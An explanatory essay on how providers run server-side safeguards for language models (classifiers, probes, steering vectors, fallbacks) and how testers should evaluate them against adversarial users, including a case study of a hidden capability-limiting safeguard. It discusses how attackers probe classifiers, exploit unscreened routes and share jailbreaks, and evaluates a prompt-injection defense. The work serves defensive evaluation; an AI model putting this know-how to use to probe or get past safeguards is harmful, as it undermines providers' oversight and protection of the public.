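# Evaluating server-side safeguards for language models against adversarial users

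## Where safeguards sit in a model service and what users see of them

Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google run large language models on their own machines. Customers reach the models through an app or an API, the interface that other companies' programs call. The serving stack is the software between a user's request and the model's reply. A server-side safeguard is a protective measure that the provider applies in that software, where users can't alter it. Some of these safeguards block a request, some send it to a weaker model, and some change the prompt or the model's internal computation without any notice.

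Much now depends on server-side safeguards. In June 2026 Anthropic released one model in two forms. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) reports that both have the same weights, the learned numbers that make up a model. Claude Mythos 5 went to a small number of vetted partners. Claude Fable 5 went to the public, with extra classifiers (programs that sort requests into permitted and prohibited) to keep users from its full abilities in biology and cybersecurity. A user who can reliably get past those classifiers therefore has something close to Mythos 5.

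### Usage policies and trained refusals

A usage policy sets out what customers may not do and gives the provider grounds for closing an account, but it doesn't by itself stop anyone from breaking the rules. Anthropic added classifiers for frontier model development even though its terms already forbade customers to build competing models with Claude, because written rules have the least effect on the people most willing to break them.

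Trained refusals are built into the model's weights during training, when the developer rewards the model for declining certain requests. They work only if the model treats a request as one to decline, and how a user phrases the request can change that. A jailbreak, or bypass, is a way of prompting that gets past a model's safeguards. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes safeguards that Google DeepMind built for its Gemini models and gives the weakness of trained refusals as the reason for adding a separate monitor.

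To a user, a trained refusal and a classifier's block can look alike. In the Claude API, both carry the stop reason "refusal", according to an Anthropic billing guide, and a separate category field shows which classifier acted. A tester who counts refusals without reading that field won't know whether the model or a classifier produced them.

### One request, followed through the stack

An engineer defending a system might paste in some code and ask whether an outsider could exploit a flaw in it, and a thief might send exactly the same words. A provider doesn't need to use every safeguard described here, but each has a natural place along the request's path.

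An input classifier may score the request before the model writes anything. The classifier can be a small trained program or a second language model instructed to judge the request. What the user sees if the request is refused depends on the product. Anthropic's developer page *Refusals and fallback* says that the API sends the calling program a normal response with no text, marked as a refusal, usually with a category such as "cyber" or "bio" and a short explanation.

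A provider can also let a request through but rewrite it, or add an instruction to it, before the model reads it. This is called hidden prompt modification, and the user sees only the answer. Hong, Wu and colleagues (2025) note in *SoK*, a survey of 272 papers on prompt security, that the effect of added safety instructions depends heavily on their exact wording.

Other hidden changes alter the model's computation. At every layer, the model represents each token (a word or part of a word) as a long list of numbers called activations. A steering vector $v$ is a fixed list of the same length that the stack adds to the activations $h$, giving $h + \alpha v$, where $\alpha$ sets the strength of the change. A well-chosen vector moves the output toward or away from some behaviour, such as giving detailed technical help. Parameter-efficient fine-tuning can have the same effect. The provider trains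 a small number of weights, leaves the rest of the model alone, and can then apply the change to selected requests.

Neither method shows the user a message. If the provider uses one to deliberately weaken an answer without saying so, this is called silent degradation. The engineer gets a mediocre reply and can't tell whether the model is just bad at the task. The programmer Simon Willison quotes Anthropic's original wording, which listed prompt modification, steering vectors and fine-tuning as hidden safeguards for one narrow class of requests to Fable 5. Anthropic replaced them with a visible fallback within days.

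An activation probe reads the activations and leaves them unchanged. The simplest one that Kramár and colleagues describe computes

$$\text{score} = \sigma\!\left(\frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} w^\top x_j + b\right)$$

where $x_j$ is the list of activations for token $j$, $n$ is the number of tokens, and $\sigma$ squeezes the result into the range from 0 to 1. The developers learn $w$ and $b$ from labelled examples of harmful and harmless requests. If the score exceeds a threshold $\tau$, the stack acts. The model has to produce the activations anyway, so a probe is very cheap: more than 10,000 times cheaper, in their tests, than a language model doing the same job. It is also brittle. Probes trained on short prompts did badly on long ones, where an average over all tokens can drown a short harmful passage, and the team got better results from designs that look for the highest-scoring token or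 stretch of text.

Probes often work as a first filter. In the cascade that Kramár and colleagues tested, requests with low probe scores pass, those with high scores count as harmful, and a language model judges only the uncertain ones in between. The cascade sent under a tenth of requests to the language model and still missed fewer attacks than the language model did alone, though the error bars were wide.

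OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a related arrangement, in which activation classifiers pause the reply as it streams to the user while a separate check runs. Users can see additional checks of this general kind. OpenAI says on a help page about GPT-5.6 that people using Codex, its coding tool, get a notice that the request "requires additional safety checks", sometimes with an offer to retry on a faster and less capable model. Then either the answer continues or the user sees "This content can't be shown". OpenAI adds that such a notice doesn't by itself mean it has found a policy breach.

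An output classifier scores the model's reply. Anthropic has run classifiers on replies as they stream since its Claude 4 models, according to *Handle streaming refusals*. Some replies look harmless until they are read with the question, so the company's newer system, Constitutional Classifiers++, evaluates the two together, according to *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*. When a classifier stops a reply mid-stream, the user sees the text break off. Anthropic tells developers to discard the partial reply, but an attacker will keep it, so a tester has to grade the text that got out as well as record that the safeguard fired.

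Instead of blocking a flagged request, the stack may send it to a less capable model, which is called a fallback. In Anthropic's apps, a flagged Fable 5 request goes automatically to the company's most recent Opus model, and the user gets a notice naming that model. API customers get a block unless they have set up a fallback. After one fallback, later turns of the same conversation can go straight to the weaker model for about an hour. OpenAI has also used fallbacks, and its *Cyber Safety* warned Codex users that the company might reroute their requests to GPT-5.2. Visible fallbacks also help evaluators. Inspect, the UK AI Security Institute's testing tool, records which model served each reply, as UK AISI's *Fallbacks* describes.

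Some safeguards act only after the reply has gone out. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) lists offline detection and threat disruption alongside trained refusals and live classifiers. Reviewing logs takes longer, but it can link requests that look innocent individually, and it can lead to a ban. According to OpenAI's *Cybersecurity checks*, OpenAI temporarily withdraws an API customer's access if suspicious activity passes certain thresholds, and the API returns an error code. If the customer gives each end user a separate identifier, OpenAI may block only the offender, after human review and warnings. Otherwise, the whole organisation may lose access.

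OpenAI also has milder measures. When an account has many recent flags, OpenAI can run extra checks on every request from it to certain models, whatever the subject, and the user notices the delay. For accounts that OpenAI assesses as higher risk, the model refuses a broader range of cybersecurity requests, and the user may just think the model is unusually cautious.

### Enforced and visible are different properties

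An enforced control acts on every request whether or not the user cooperates. A control is visible if the user is told when it has acted, and hidden if not. Enforced and unenforced controls can each be visible or hidden, so a control that users can't see isn't necessarily hard to get around.

| | Visible | Hidden |
|---|---|---|
| **Enforced** | A classifier sends a flagged request to a weaker model, and the app names that model | The stack adds a steering vector to a flagged request and says nothing |
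| **Weakly enforced** | A monitor pauses an agent's task, and the user decides whether to resume | The stack adds an instruction to hold back, which the model may ignore |

OpenAI monitors Astra for actions that go beyond what the user asked, and this monitoring can pause a task. In some products, the user can review an explanation and let the task resume. This is sensible when the concern is a model exceeding its instructions, but it does very little to stop a user who wants the harmful action, since that user can lift the pause.

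People most often misjudge the hidden instruction. Even if the stack inserts it every time, the model may not follow it, because the instruction is only more text in the prompt and the model may give more weight to other text there, including what the user wrote. A tester therefore has to measure the replies, since confirming that the stack added the instruction proves very little about its effect.

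Enforcement doesn't guarantee accuracy either. A classifier can screen every request and still get many of them wrong.

### The threshold and its two errors

A classifier can miss an attack or produce a false positive, which is a harmless request that the safeguard blocks, reroutes or degrades. Most classifiers give a score, and the provider chooses the threshold above which the stack acts. Lowering the threshold catches more attacks but also produces more false positives.

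Take an invented service that receives 1 million requests, of which 100 are harmful. The same classifier runs at two thresholds.

| | Low threshold | High threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests caught | 95 | 70 |
| Harmful requests missed | 5 | 30 |
| Harmless requests blocked | 9,999 (1%) | about 500 (0.05%) |
| Share of blocked requests that are harmful | 0.9% | about 12% |

Moving from the high threshold to the low one catches 25 more harmful requests and blocks roughly 9,500 more harmless ones, or about 380 for each additional harmful one caught. Even at the high threshold, most blocked requests are harmless. Harmful requests are so rare here that even if the classifier wrongly blocks only a tiny fraction of harmless requests, those outnumber the harmful ones, so the result doesn't mean the classifier is poor.

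How many more harmless requests a provider should block to catch one more harmful request is a judgement about harm, and companies have judged differently. Kramár and colleagues set their thresholds by minimising a weighted sum of the miss and false-alarm rates, with the heaviest weight on false alarms in ordinary traffic. Anthropic says it put robustness and coverage first so that it could launch Fable 5 sooner, and would work on precision afterwards. Deliberately blocking some harmless requests, so as to miss fewer harmful ones, gives a provider a safety margin. In cybersecurity, that margin blocks more legitimate work, because attackers' requests resemble defenders' requests and, to a lesser degree, everyday programming.

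How much a false alarm matters also depends on what happens to a flagged request. If a flag only triggers a second, more careful check, a false alarm uses some computing time and perhaps adds a short delay, so the service can tolerate many more of them at the first stage. If a flag blocks the request, the engineer with the code question gets no answer.

### Users who try again

Adversarial users want a reply that the provider prohibits and will change their approach to get it, whereas the invented example assumes a fixed set of harmful requests. For biological and chemical risks, OpenAI's threat models cover individuals acting alone, non-state groups, state programmes, insiders and autonomous agents. Its cybersecurity threat model includes repeated attempts, stolen accounts of trusted customers, and harmful projects split into permissible pieces across sessions and accounts.

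A user whose attempt fails can usually try again, because a public service has to keep answering strangers. The user can rephrase the request, start a new conversation or switch accounts, and each refusal reveals a little about where the boundary lies. Providers try to discourage repeated attempts. Anthropic bills for some refusals even when the model has produced no text, with the stated aim of disrupting bypass attempts at scale. It does this only in categories where it measures few false positives, which don't include cybersecurity. Rate limits and account suspensions also slow people down.

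Small failure rates add up over repeated attempts. If a safeguard stops 95% of attempts and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of 20 succeeds is $1 - 0.95^{20}$, or about 64%. Real attempts aren't independent. An attacker who learns from failures will do better than this, and one who keeps repeating an idea that doesn't work, or loses the account after the fifth attempt, will do worse.

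The usual measure is the attack success rate, the share of attempts that a grader judges to have produced the prohibited result. OpenAI reported that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in its set of cybersecurity jailbreaks and the older GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59%. If every other reply counted as a success, the attack success rates would be 8.5% and 41%. Hong and colleagues argue that the rate depends on the combination of model, attack, defence, sample of requests and grader. They also found that a rate can be low because the model failed to carry out the altered request, with no gain in safety.

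Whether the attacks could change during the test matters a great deal. A static attack set is a fixed list of attacks that isn't tailored to the safeguard under test. In an adaptive attack, the attacker revises the attack based on how the safeguard works or responds. OpenAI tested Astra's trained refusals both ways, with the production classifiers switched off. In the adaptive test, automated attackers could read each answer and adjust over several turns. Given $n$ attempts, the model passed only if it gave no unsafe help in any of them. This scoring reflects a persistent user's behaviour much more closely. Kramár and colleagues, whose probes rivalled far more expensive classifiers on fixed test data, state that their techniques don't significantly reduce the success rate of adaptive attacks.

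## Enforcement, visibility and secrecy in security engineering

Security engineers disagreed about enforced and secret controls long before language models existed. Their best-known rules come from writing about military ciphers and shared computers, where a check usually had a definite right answer, such as whether a person's name was on a file's access list. A classifier that judges requests has no such list, so some of these rules apply to it fully and others only partly.

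### The reference monitor

In a 1972 planning study for the US Air Force, James Anderson described a reference monitor, a component that checks every attempt by a program to use a file or another protected resource. As *Composable Trust for Language Models* (Shkolnikov, 2026) summarizes it, the monitor has to be tamper-proof, always invoked and small enough for people to verify completely.

A server-side classifier can be made to run for every request. Whether it does depends on how the serving stack routes requests, so an engineer can check by reading the routing code and searching the logs for replies that no classifier scored.

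The classifier can also be tamper-proof, in the sense that users can't reach its weights or threshold. But a monitor like Anderson's checks only who is asking and what they want to use, so the wording of a request can't change its decision. A classifier's input is text that the attacker wrote, so the attacker can influence the verdict without altering the classifier.

A learned safeguard falls short on verification, only partly because of its size. The simplest probe that Kramár and colleagues describe is one list of weights and a constant. A patient person could read every number in it but still couldn't confirm that the probe is correct, because nobody has a precise definition of a harmful request to check it against.

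The claims "every request goes through the classifier" and "the classifier stops harmful requests" need separate evidence. If a fraction $c$ of harmful requests reaches the classifier and it catches a fraction $r$ of those, it stops a fraction $c \times r$ of all harmful requests. Good engineering can make $c$ equal to 1, but $r$ can only be estimated by testing, and the estimate holds only for attacks like the ones in the test. An average value of $c$ can also be misleading. Suppose the classifier screens 99% of traffic but skips one old API route. An attacker who finds that route will send everything through it, which makes $c$ equal to 0 for that attacker.

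### Checks that run on the user's side

The non-profit organisation MITRE maintains a public catalogue of software weaknesses. Its entry CWE-602, "client-side enforcement of server-side security", covers products whose server relies on the client (the software on the user's side) to perform a check that protects the server. Anyone who controls the client can remove the check or write another client without it. The usual remedy is to repeat the check on the server.

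If a chat app screens prompts only on the phone, a user can bypass the check by contacting the server without the app. The check may still be worth having because it can warn honest users early.

Testers can easily overlook facts that the server accepts from the client without checking. For example, OpenAI can block a single end user by an identifier, but the API customer's own software writes that identifier, so it helps against a dishonest end user only if the customer is honest. A tester should therefore trace each fact that a safeguard relies on back to its origin. The provider can authenticate an account itself, but a user can rewrite anything the client sends, including a copy of the conversation so far.

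A hidden instruction in the prompt has a fault similar to CWE-602, though that category doesn't cover it because the provider adds the instruction on its own machines. Shkolnikov argues that such an instruction relies on an untrusted component, the model, to act as its own reference monitor, and meets none of the three requirements for one.

### A proven boundary next to a measured defence

Shkolnikov's alternative takes some decisions away from the model entirely. It defends against prompt injection, in which an attacker plants instructions in material that the model reads. Text reaches the model through channels with fixed levels of trust. The operator's instruction ranks highest, followed by the user's request, retrieved documents, and anything returned by the web or tools.

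Ordinary program code, which Shkolnikov calls the monitor, then applies a few rules:

- It takes the task from the most trusted channel present.
- When it combines several inputs, the result gets the lowest trust level among them.
- It permits an action in the outside world only if the inputs controlling that action are trusted enough.

None of these rules depends on a document's content, so no wording can change the outcome. The small number of trust levels makes a proof practical. Shkolnikov checked the rules over 8,729 input configurations and found no counterexample, and a further mathematical argument extends the result to inputs combined any number of times. The proof assumes that nobody has compromised the monitor, the labelling of channels or the component that carries out actions, but it holds however the model behaves.

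The proof covers the system's actions but not the text of its replies. To protect the text, the model first rewrites each less trusted input as plain facts with the commands removed, and then reads the results in labelled blocks. With this method, a Gemma 4 26B model resisted 94% of injected instructions in a fixed set of attacks, up from 27%. It resisted 87% when another model adapted its attacks, with up to ten attacks per scenario. In one failure on the fixed set, the system was supposed to summarise the relationship between two characters but followed the attacker's instruction to write a haiku about it. None of the attacks caused an unauthorised action.

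Unlike the proof, the measured figures depend on the sample and the grader. The defence held in 26 of the 30 adaptive scenarios, or 87%, with a 95% confidence interval of 70% to 95%. The interval for the fixed attacks is 88% to 97%. The two intervals overlap too much to show whether adaptation weakened the defence.

Changing the grader made a much larger difference. The main figures count a failure only if the output carries out the injected instruction. Under a more lenient grader, the defended system scored 98% and the undefended one 97.6%, so the defence seemed to add almost nothing. A crude word match gave the defended system 85%, partly because it counted correct refusals as failures when they quoted the attacker's word. Shkolnikov designed both the defence and the test, and ran them on one fairly small model.

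A provider guarding against misuse can copy only some of this, because the harm is usually in the text itself, which Shkolnikov's proof leaves out. The provider could try to prove that only approved accounts reach a less restricted model, that no text reaches the user before the output classifier has scored it, or that a flagged request never goes to the stronger model. It would still have to measure whether the classifier flagged the right requests.

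### Saltzer and Schroeder's principles

Saltzer and Schroeder, in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975), proposed eight design principles because they knew of no general method for building a large system without security flaws. A secure system must prevent all unauthorised use, and to prove that it does, someone would have to show that they had anticipated every possible threat. The paper presents the principles as warnings. If a design violates one, its builders should examine that part carefully and either account for the problem or make sure it doesn't matter. Four of the eight are most relevant to a model service.

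**Complete mediation** means that the system checks every access to every object, including during start-up, recovery and maintenance. A tester should find out what happens when a classifier times out or restarts, and whether the same checks cover the app, the API and batch jobs.

Saltzer and Schroeder are also wary of systems that reuse the result of an earlier check, since the right answer may have changed. Anthropic's fallback reuses a result when it keeps a flagged conversation on the weaker model, but this errs towards caution. Reusing an approval would be much riskier, because a conversation that was harmless at the third message may become harmful by the tenth.

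**Fail-safe defaults** mean that the system refuses access unless some rule permits it. The argument for them is that they make mistakes easier to discover. When a permission rule is wrong, the system usually refuses someone who should have access, and that person complains. When a system instead admits everyone except those it recognises as forbidden, its mistakes let in people who have no reason to report them.

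Misuse classifiers usually permit whatever they don't recognise as forbidden, because nobody can list in advance everything a general assistant may discuss. Their misses therefore tend to go unnoticed, and a month with no known misses is weak evidence that a safeguard works. A provider can still deny by default in some places. Anthropic did this when it gave Claude Mythos 5 only to partners it had vetted, and any provider can withhold a reply when a classifier fails to return a score.

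**Psychological acceptability** means that protection should be easy to use correctly and should match users' idea of what it does. Saltzer and Schroeder had in mind users who want to be protected. Adversarial users don't, but the safeguard also affects many other people. An engineer who asks whether her code has a flaw may take a weaker model's "no" for the stronger model's answer if nobody tells her about the switch. Developers who use the API have to handle refusals, configure fallbacks and discard partial replies, and the more awkward those steps are, the more often they will get one wrong.

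**Open design**, the principle that bears on secrecy, means that protection should depend on keys or passwords rather than on attackers not knowing how it works, because keys and passwords are easier to guard. The principle is much older than computers.

### Kerckhoffs's principle

In *La cryptographie militaire* (1883), Auguste Kerckhoffs listed six requirements for an army's cipher. The second is that the system must not require secrecy and must be able to fall into enemy hands without causing trouble. Only the key stays secret, and the correspondents must be able to change it whenever they like. Petitcolas gives the modern version in *Kerckhoffs’ Principle*: a cipher's security must depend only on the choice of its keys, and everything else should be considered public knowledge.

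The French army used a code dictionary, and every officer who needed to send messages needed a copy. Kerckhoffs reasoned that if many people carried the secret, the army could lose it in any engagement involving one of them, even if none of them was corrupt.

Kerckhoffs also rejected the argument that a cipher was good enough if the enemy needed three or four hours to read a message, because wartime orders would be stale by then. He answered that some messages matter for longer, and that once the enemy has broken one message, they can immediately read every later message with the same key. A provider can make the same mistake by assuming that a safeguard is good enough because a skilled person needs 40 hours to find a bypass. If the bypass is a universal jailbreak, one technique that unlocks a wide range of prohibited requests, someone has to spend the 40 hours only once.

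During the Russo-Turkish war, a dispatch in one of the French War Ministry's ciphers arrived on a Sunday, when the official who handled the cipher was away. The minister asked his son, a staff officer, to try to read it without the key, and the son succeeded within a few hours. Nobody at the ministry seems to have known the cipher was this weak until someone competent tried to break it.

Kerckhoffs asked for a cipher that nobody could break in practice. He didn't demand a mathematical proof of strength, which he thought impossible for a system that met his conditions. His principle can therefore apply to learned safeguards, which nobody can prove correct either. The harder problem is that a learned safeguard may have nothing that works as a key.

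### Four things a provider can keep secret

Secrecy is reliable for a good cipher key because watching the system work doesn't reveal the key, and replacing a leaked key restores the cipher's full strength. A provider can try to hide a safeguard's existence, its design, its weights and thresholds, or its verdict on a particular request, but some of these resemble a key much more than others.

Once people learn that a safeguard exists, the provider can't make its existence secret again. They can find out from staff, from documents, or by noticing that answers on one subject have become strangely poor. The provider can build another safeguard and hide that one, but this is a new project. A provider can also disclose that safeguards exist without telling users when one affects them. In its original wording about Fable 5, Anthropic told everyone that hidden safeguards existed, but a user affected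 by one would have received no notice.

A safeguard's design is what Kerckhoffs meant by the material part of a cipher, and users can infer some of it from ordinary use. A reply that breaks off halfway suggests an output classifier, and a pause suggests a second check. Providers also publish much about their designs in system cards and research papers. Changing a design can take months, and people who knew the old one will guess much of the new one.

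Weights and thresholds look most like a key, because they are numbers on a guarded machine, outsiders don't need them, and a provider can change them by retraining the classifier or moving the threshold. But each use reveals some information about them. A wrong guess at a four-letter password rules out only one of 456,976 possibilities, whereas a classifier treats similar requests in similar ways, so a user can learn something about many requests from one verdict. Replacing a classifier is also less effective than replacing a key. A new random key is unrelated to the old one, but a classifier retrained on much the same examples will probably miss many of the same attacks.

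The verdict on a request is hardest to hide, because a visible control reveals it. Anthropic's argument that users can probe visible safeguards rests on this. With a hidden control, the user has to infer the verdict from the answer. An expert in the subject can often do this, but a beginner may not be able to. A provider cannot replace a leaked verdict without changing how the classifier judges such requests.

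None of the four is a real key, but a model service does have real keys in its customers' credentials. A provider can revoke a stolen credential, and sending a million requests from one account doesn't reveal the credentials of another. Where access to a model depends on vetting, the secret protecting that access is a credential, so the provider can publish how the vetting system works without giving anyone access.

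### When hiding a defence helps

Open design was never a universal rule. An army, for example, doesn't publish the positions of its mines. The American law professor Peter Swire tried to explain why good advice about disclosure differs so much between cases. He developed the main ideas in a draft, *What Should be Hidden and Open in Computer Security* (Swire, 2001), and published the model in a 2004 article, which Cybersecurity Wiki summarises in *A Model for When Disclosure Helps Security*.

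Swire gives the example of a pit covered with leaves on the path to a house. The first trespasser may well fall in, but if he survives, he will avoid the pit next time and can tell his friends or post its location on the internet. The hidden pit therefore works best against a first attack, and becomes less effective the more often people attack, the more they learn each time, and the more they tell each other. The owner can regain some of the advantage by digging several pits, or by filling in old ones and digging new ones at unpredictable times.

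A small invented calculation shows how much sharing matters. Suppose that an attacker who knows the design of a safeguard succeeds in a fraction $p$ of attempts, that working out the design takes $m$ attempts which all fail, and that $k$ attackers share what they learn. The average number of attempts per attacker is then

$$\frac{1}{p} + \frac{m}{k}$$

With $p = 0.02$ and $m = 200$, a lone attacker needs 250 attempts on average, 200 of them because the design is secret. If 1,000 attackers share what they learn about the design, each needs 50.2 on average. Improving the classifier so that $p$ falls to 0.01 adds 50 attempts for every attacker, whether or not they share information. The provider can also change the design, but this forces attackers to repeat the $m$ attempts only if the change is big enough that they have to start afresh.

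A public language model is close to the worst case for hiding a defence, because strangers can send it requests all day, it answers each one, and its users share what they learn. In a reply included in Shostack (2004), a blog post, Swire admitted that one part of his model, how much attackers learn from an attack, is often hard to estimate. He also accepted that there is less reason to withhold information if attackers need only enough of it to keep trying until something works. People who attack language models are often in that position, because they can see for themselves when an answer is good enough.

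Running the safeguard on the provider's machines helps the defender in two ways. The provider can change a classifier overnight without sending new software to anyone, so it can change its hidden defenses more often than a software company can. It can also cut off an attacker's access. When the security researcher Dave Aitel objected that an attacker can run a program as many times as necessary, Swire replied that this isn't always true, for example when the program runs on someone else's system and the attacker lacks continuous access. *Re* (Aitel, 2004) quotes the exchange. Swire's reply fits a provider that limits requests and bans accounts, but it fits badly if a banned user can open another account the same day.

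Swire makes an exception for surveillance. A trespasser discovers a pit by falling into it but can walk past a hidden camera without noticing it. Log review is like the camera because it happens after the provider sends the reply and doesn't change it. The provider reveals something when it acts on what it found, but a user banned a week later can't tell which of several hundred requests caused the ban. Providers therefore have a much better case for keeping the details of log review secret than for hiding the design of a classifier that responds to every request.

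### What secrecy can buy

Saltzer and Schroeder gave three reasons for open design, and one is weaker for a server-side safeguard. They thought it unrealistic to keep the design of a widely distributed system secret, but a provider doesn't distribute its serving stack. The other two reasons still hold. Outsiders can review an open design without endangering it, and sceptical users can judge whether it is adequate for them. In a footnote that Levchenko's *Principles* (2017) reproduces for a university course, Saltzer and Schroeder also reported that some people, especially in military security, accepted that protection shouldn't depend on ignorance but wanted to keep designs secret, because secrecy makes breaking in harder and, in particular, raises the risk of detection.

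An attacker who doesn't know a safeguard's design has to experiment, and experiments leave traces in the provider's logs. If the provider reads the logs and closes accounts, each failed attempt is a chance to catch the attacker. Otherwise, failed attempts only take up some of the attacker's time.

There is also evidence that withholding information slows attackers down. *Information Disclosure and the Diffusion of Information Security Attacks* compares attacks on software flaws after full and limited disclosure. Full disclosure made attacks spread faster and reach more of the targets, and it raised the risk of a first attack after the report. However, the study concerns specific flaws, which are more immediately useful to an attacker than a description of how a defence works. It supports delaying the publication of a working bypass until the provider has fixed it, but is much less relevant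 to whether to disclose that a service has an output classifier.

How long secrecy will delay an attacker is difficult to calculate. Saltzer and Schroeder discuss the "work factor", the effort needed to get around a protection, which designers can compare with an attacker's resources. This is easy to calculate for passwords. Someone typing guesses at a terminal could take weeks to try all 456,976 four-letter passwords, while a machine that tries a million a second needs less than half a second. Saltzer and Schroeder warn that many protections don't allow such a calculation, because an attacker defeats them by finding an error and nobody can reliably estimate how long the search will take. The same is true of learned safeguards. A tester can report how many hours one team spent, but another team may think of a better attack much sooner.

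Delaying attackers through secrecy helps most when the provider uses the time to repair weaknesses. If a provider needs a week to notice and repair a bypass, a month's delay before attackers find the next one is valuable. Delay helps much less if the weakness is permanent, particularly if the information it exposes stays dangerous. Saltzer and Schroeder note that an army can replace a tactical plan if it knows that the enemy has seen it. A provider can't take back harmful instructions that have already reached a user.

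### What testers should claim

A tester should claim only the robustness that remains when attackers know the design, and report separately what secrecy adds. The design covers the kinds of safeguard in use, where they sit in the stack, what they detect and what happens after a flag. The provider may keep the weights and thresholds secret during the test, as long as the report states this and the attackers could send about as many requests as a determined user could. If the attackers get fewer, the result depends partly on a secret that a real user would have had time to gradually uncover.

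To measure what secrecy adds, the tester can give the design to one group of attackers and withhold it from another with equal skill, time and numbers of requests. Suppose the informed group succeeds on 9 of 40 prohibited tasks and the uninformed group on 4. The safeguard's robustness is measured by the informed group's success rate, 22.5%. Secrecy seems to have prevented five further successes, although with only 40 tasks per group this difference could easily be chance. The estimate of secrecy's effect will also soon be out of date, because it applies only to attackers who haven't learned the design.

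Shkolnikov compared attackers who had a reconstructed copy of the text defence with attackers who saw only its outputs. The defence held in 87% of scenarios against each group. This suggests that secrecy added little, but a moderate difference could go undetected with 30 scenarios per group. Shkolnikov also gave the attackers who saw only outputs a grader that showed them when an attempt had worked. The comparison therefore tests the value of hiding the design from attackers who know whether their attempts worked. A provider that also wants credit for hiding those results would need to run a further test without the grader.

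## Choosing whether users are told: Claude Fable 5's hidden safeguard

A provider that flags a request has to decide what to tell the user. It can refuse openly, pass the request to a weaker model and say so, or give a deliberately weaker answer without saying so. In June 2026 Anthropic chose not to tell users when its safeguard affected one narrow class of requests to Claude Fable 5. Within about two days it apologised and switched to a visible fallback.

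### What each response gives away and costs

Suppose an engineer asks a model to speed up code that trains a language model across many machines, and a classifier flags the request.

| Response | What an attacker learns | What an honest user loses | What an outside evaluator gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Announced refusal | That this wording triggers the safeguard | The answer, though she can appeal or go elsewhere | A refusal to count separately |
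| Announced fallback | The same, along with a weaker model's answer | The gap in quality between the two models | The name of the model behind each answer |
| Silent degradation | Nothing definite, unless the attacker can judge the answer's quality | Some quality, and any chance of knowing that it has gone | A low score that looks like the model's own |

An attacker who grades a silently degraded answer may well grade it wrongly, because models also give poor answers for ordinary reasons.

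The responses also differ in how much help they give an attacker who fails to get past the classifier. A refusal gives none. A fallback gives the weaker model's help, which the provider can measure before release and which the attacker could have had anyway by choosing that model. Silent degradation gives whatever help the stronger model can still provide once degraded, and that amount is unknown until someone measures it.

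The notice is very useful to evaluators. In Anthropic's tests on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a set of command-line coding tasks, Mythos 5 scored 88% and Fable 5 scored 84.3%. The two models have the same weights, so the gap comes either from the safeguards or from chance, and evaluators can't tell which from the scores alone. If each score rests on 445 independent trials, the standard error of the difference is about 2.3 percentage points, so a gap of 3.7 points could well be chance. But the fallback record shows that safeguards intervened in 20.9% of Fable 5's trials, which then finished on Opus 4.8. An evaluator can set those trials aside and score the rest.

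Andon Labs, which has models run a simulated vending-machine business, benefited in the same way. None of its requests to Fable 5 fell back, so Anthropic could state that the findings describe the underlying model. If the safeguard had silently degraded responses, Andon Labs would have had to rely on the provider's word.

### What Anthropic announced, and how it changed

Anthropic released Fable 5 on June 9, 2026. The launch post, Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026), listed classifiers for cybersecurity, for biology and chemistry, and for distillation, which means training one model on another's outputs. Flagged requests would go to Opus 4.8, and Anthropic promised that "Users will be informed whenever this occurs."

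Anthropic described a further safeguard in the 319-page system card but not in the launch post. *Thoughts on Claude Fable’s silent safeguards* (2026), an essay from the day after the launch, reproduces the original passage in full. Anthropic wrote that it would limit Fable 5's effectiveness on requests "targeting frontier LLM development". Its examples were pipelines for pretraining (the first and largest stage of training), infrastructure for training across many machines, and machine learning chip design. The stack would modify prompts, add steering vectors or apply parameter-efficient fine-tuning instead of falling back to another model, and users would see no sign of it. Anthropic estimated that this would affect about 0.03% of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organisations.

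Willison (2026), in *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know*, believed that Anthropic had never before announced a silent intervention of this kind.

The hidden control concerned people who wanted Fable 5's help engineering a new model. Some press reports wrongly call it an anti-distillation safeguard. Distillation copies a model's abilities by training on its answers. The two measures are easy to confuse because both were aimed at rival developers, but Anthropic's original passage contrasted the hidden control with the interventions for distillation attempts, which were visible from the start. The card's changelog for June 11 also refers throughout to safeguards for frontier LLM development.

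Anthropic quickly reversed its decision to hide the safeguard. Goldman (2026), in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*, quotes a company spokesperson: "We made the wrong tradeoff, and we apologize for not getting the balance right." On June 11 Anthropic announced that flagged requests would visibly fall back to Opus 4.8 starting that week, and that the API would return a reason for each refusal. The next day it suspended all access to Fable 5 under a US government directive.

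Anthropic also rewrote the system card to describe the visible fallback and removed a footnote about the alignment properties of models running the earlier safeguard. Anyone who wants the original wording now has to rely on copies other people made. Testers who judge a safeguard against its published description should therefore save a dated copy before they start.

### Why Anthropic chose silence

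Anthropic explained why it hid the safeguard in a post, which frb1 reproduces in full in *Anthropic makes Fable 5's invisible safeguards visible after backlash*. According to the post, users can probe a visible safeguard, so it has to be robust, which takes time. A hidden one could have a narrower target, which would let the company ship quickly with very few false positives.

This reasoning depends on the safety margin. If users see every verdict, they can look for wordings that are just barely permitted, so the provider has to widen the margin by blocking more harmless requests. Hiding the verdicts lets the boundary follow the prohibited requests more closely. Consistent with this, Anthropic warned when it switched to the visible version that it expected that version to be easier to work around, and that keeping it robust would mean more false positives until the classifiers improved.

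*Thoughts on Claude Fable’s silent safeguards* criticizes the policy but gives a similar argument in Anthropic's defense. Automated searches for jailbreaks improve by learning which attempts succeeded, and it is much harder to tell that an attempt failed from a slightly worse answer than from a notice.

How much protection this gives depends on the attacker. One commenter on the essay expected Chinese developers to recognise the degraded answers within a few hours and then treat them like refusals. Another doubted this, because a developer who has never seen Fable 5's full ability on such work has nothing to compare the answers with.

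The doubter is probably right about single answers, but a rival laboratory could compare Fable 5's lead over Opus 4.8 on ordinary programming with its lead on training infrastructure. If the lead disappeared on one subject, the laboratory would have good reason to suspect a hidden control. Companies that build frontier models test models routinely, so they are better placed to make this comparison than almost anyone the safeguard might affect by mistake.

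The estimate of 0.03% counts correct and mistaken interventions together, so it doesn't show that the safeguard was accurate. At that rate, the safeguard would intervene in 300 of every million requests. If 200 of the million were attempts at frontier development and the safeguard caught them all, a third of its interventions would be false positives. If there were only 30 such attempts, nine-tenths of the interventions would be false positives. Anthropic claimed very few false positives, but users had no way to check.

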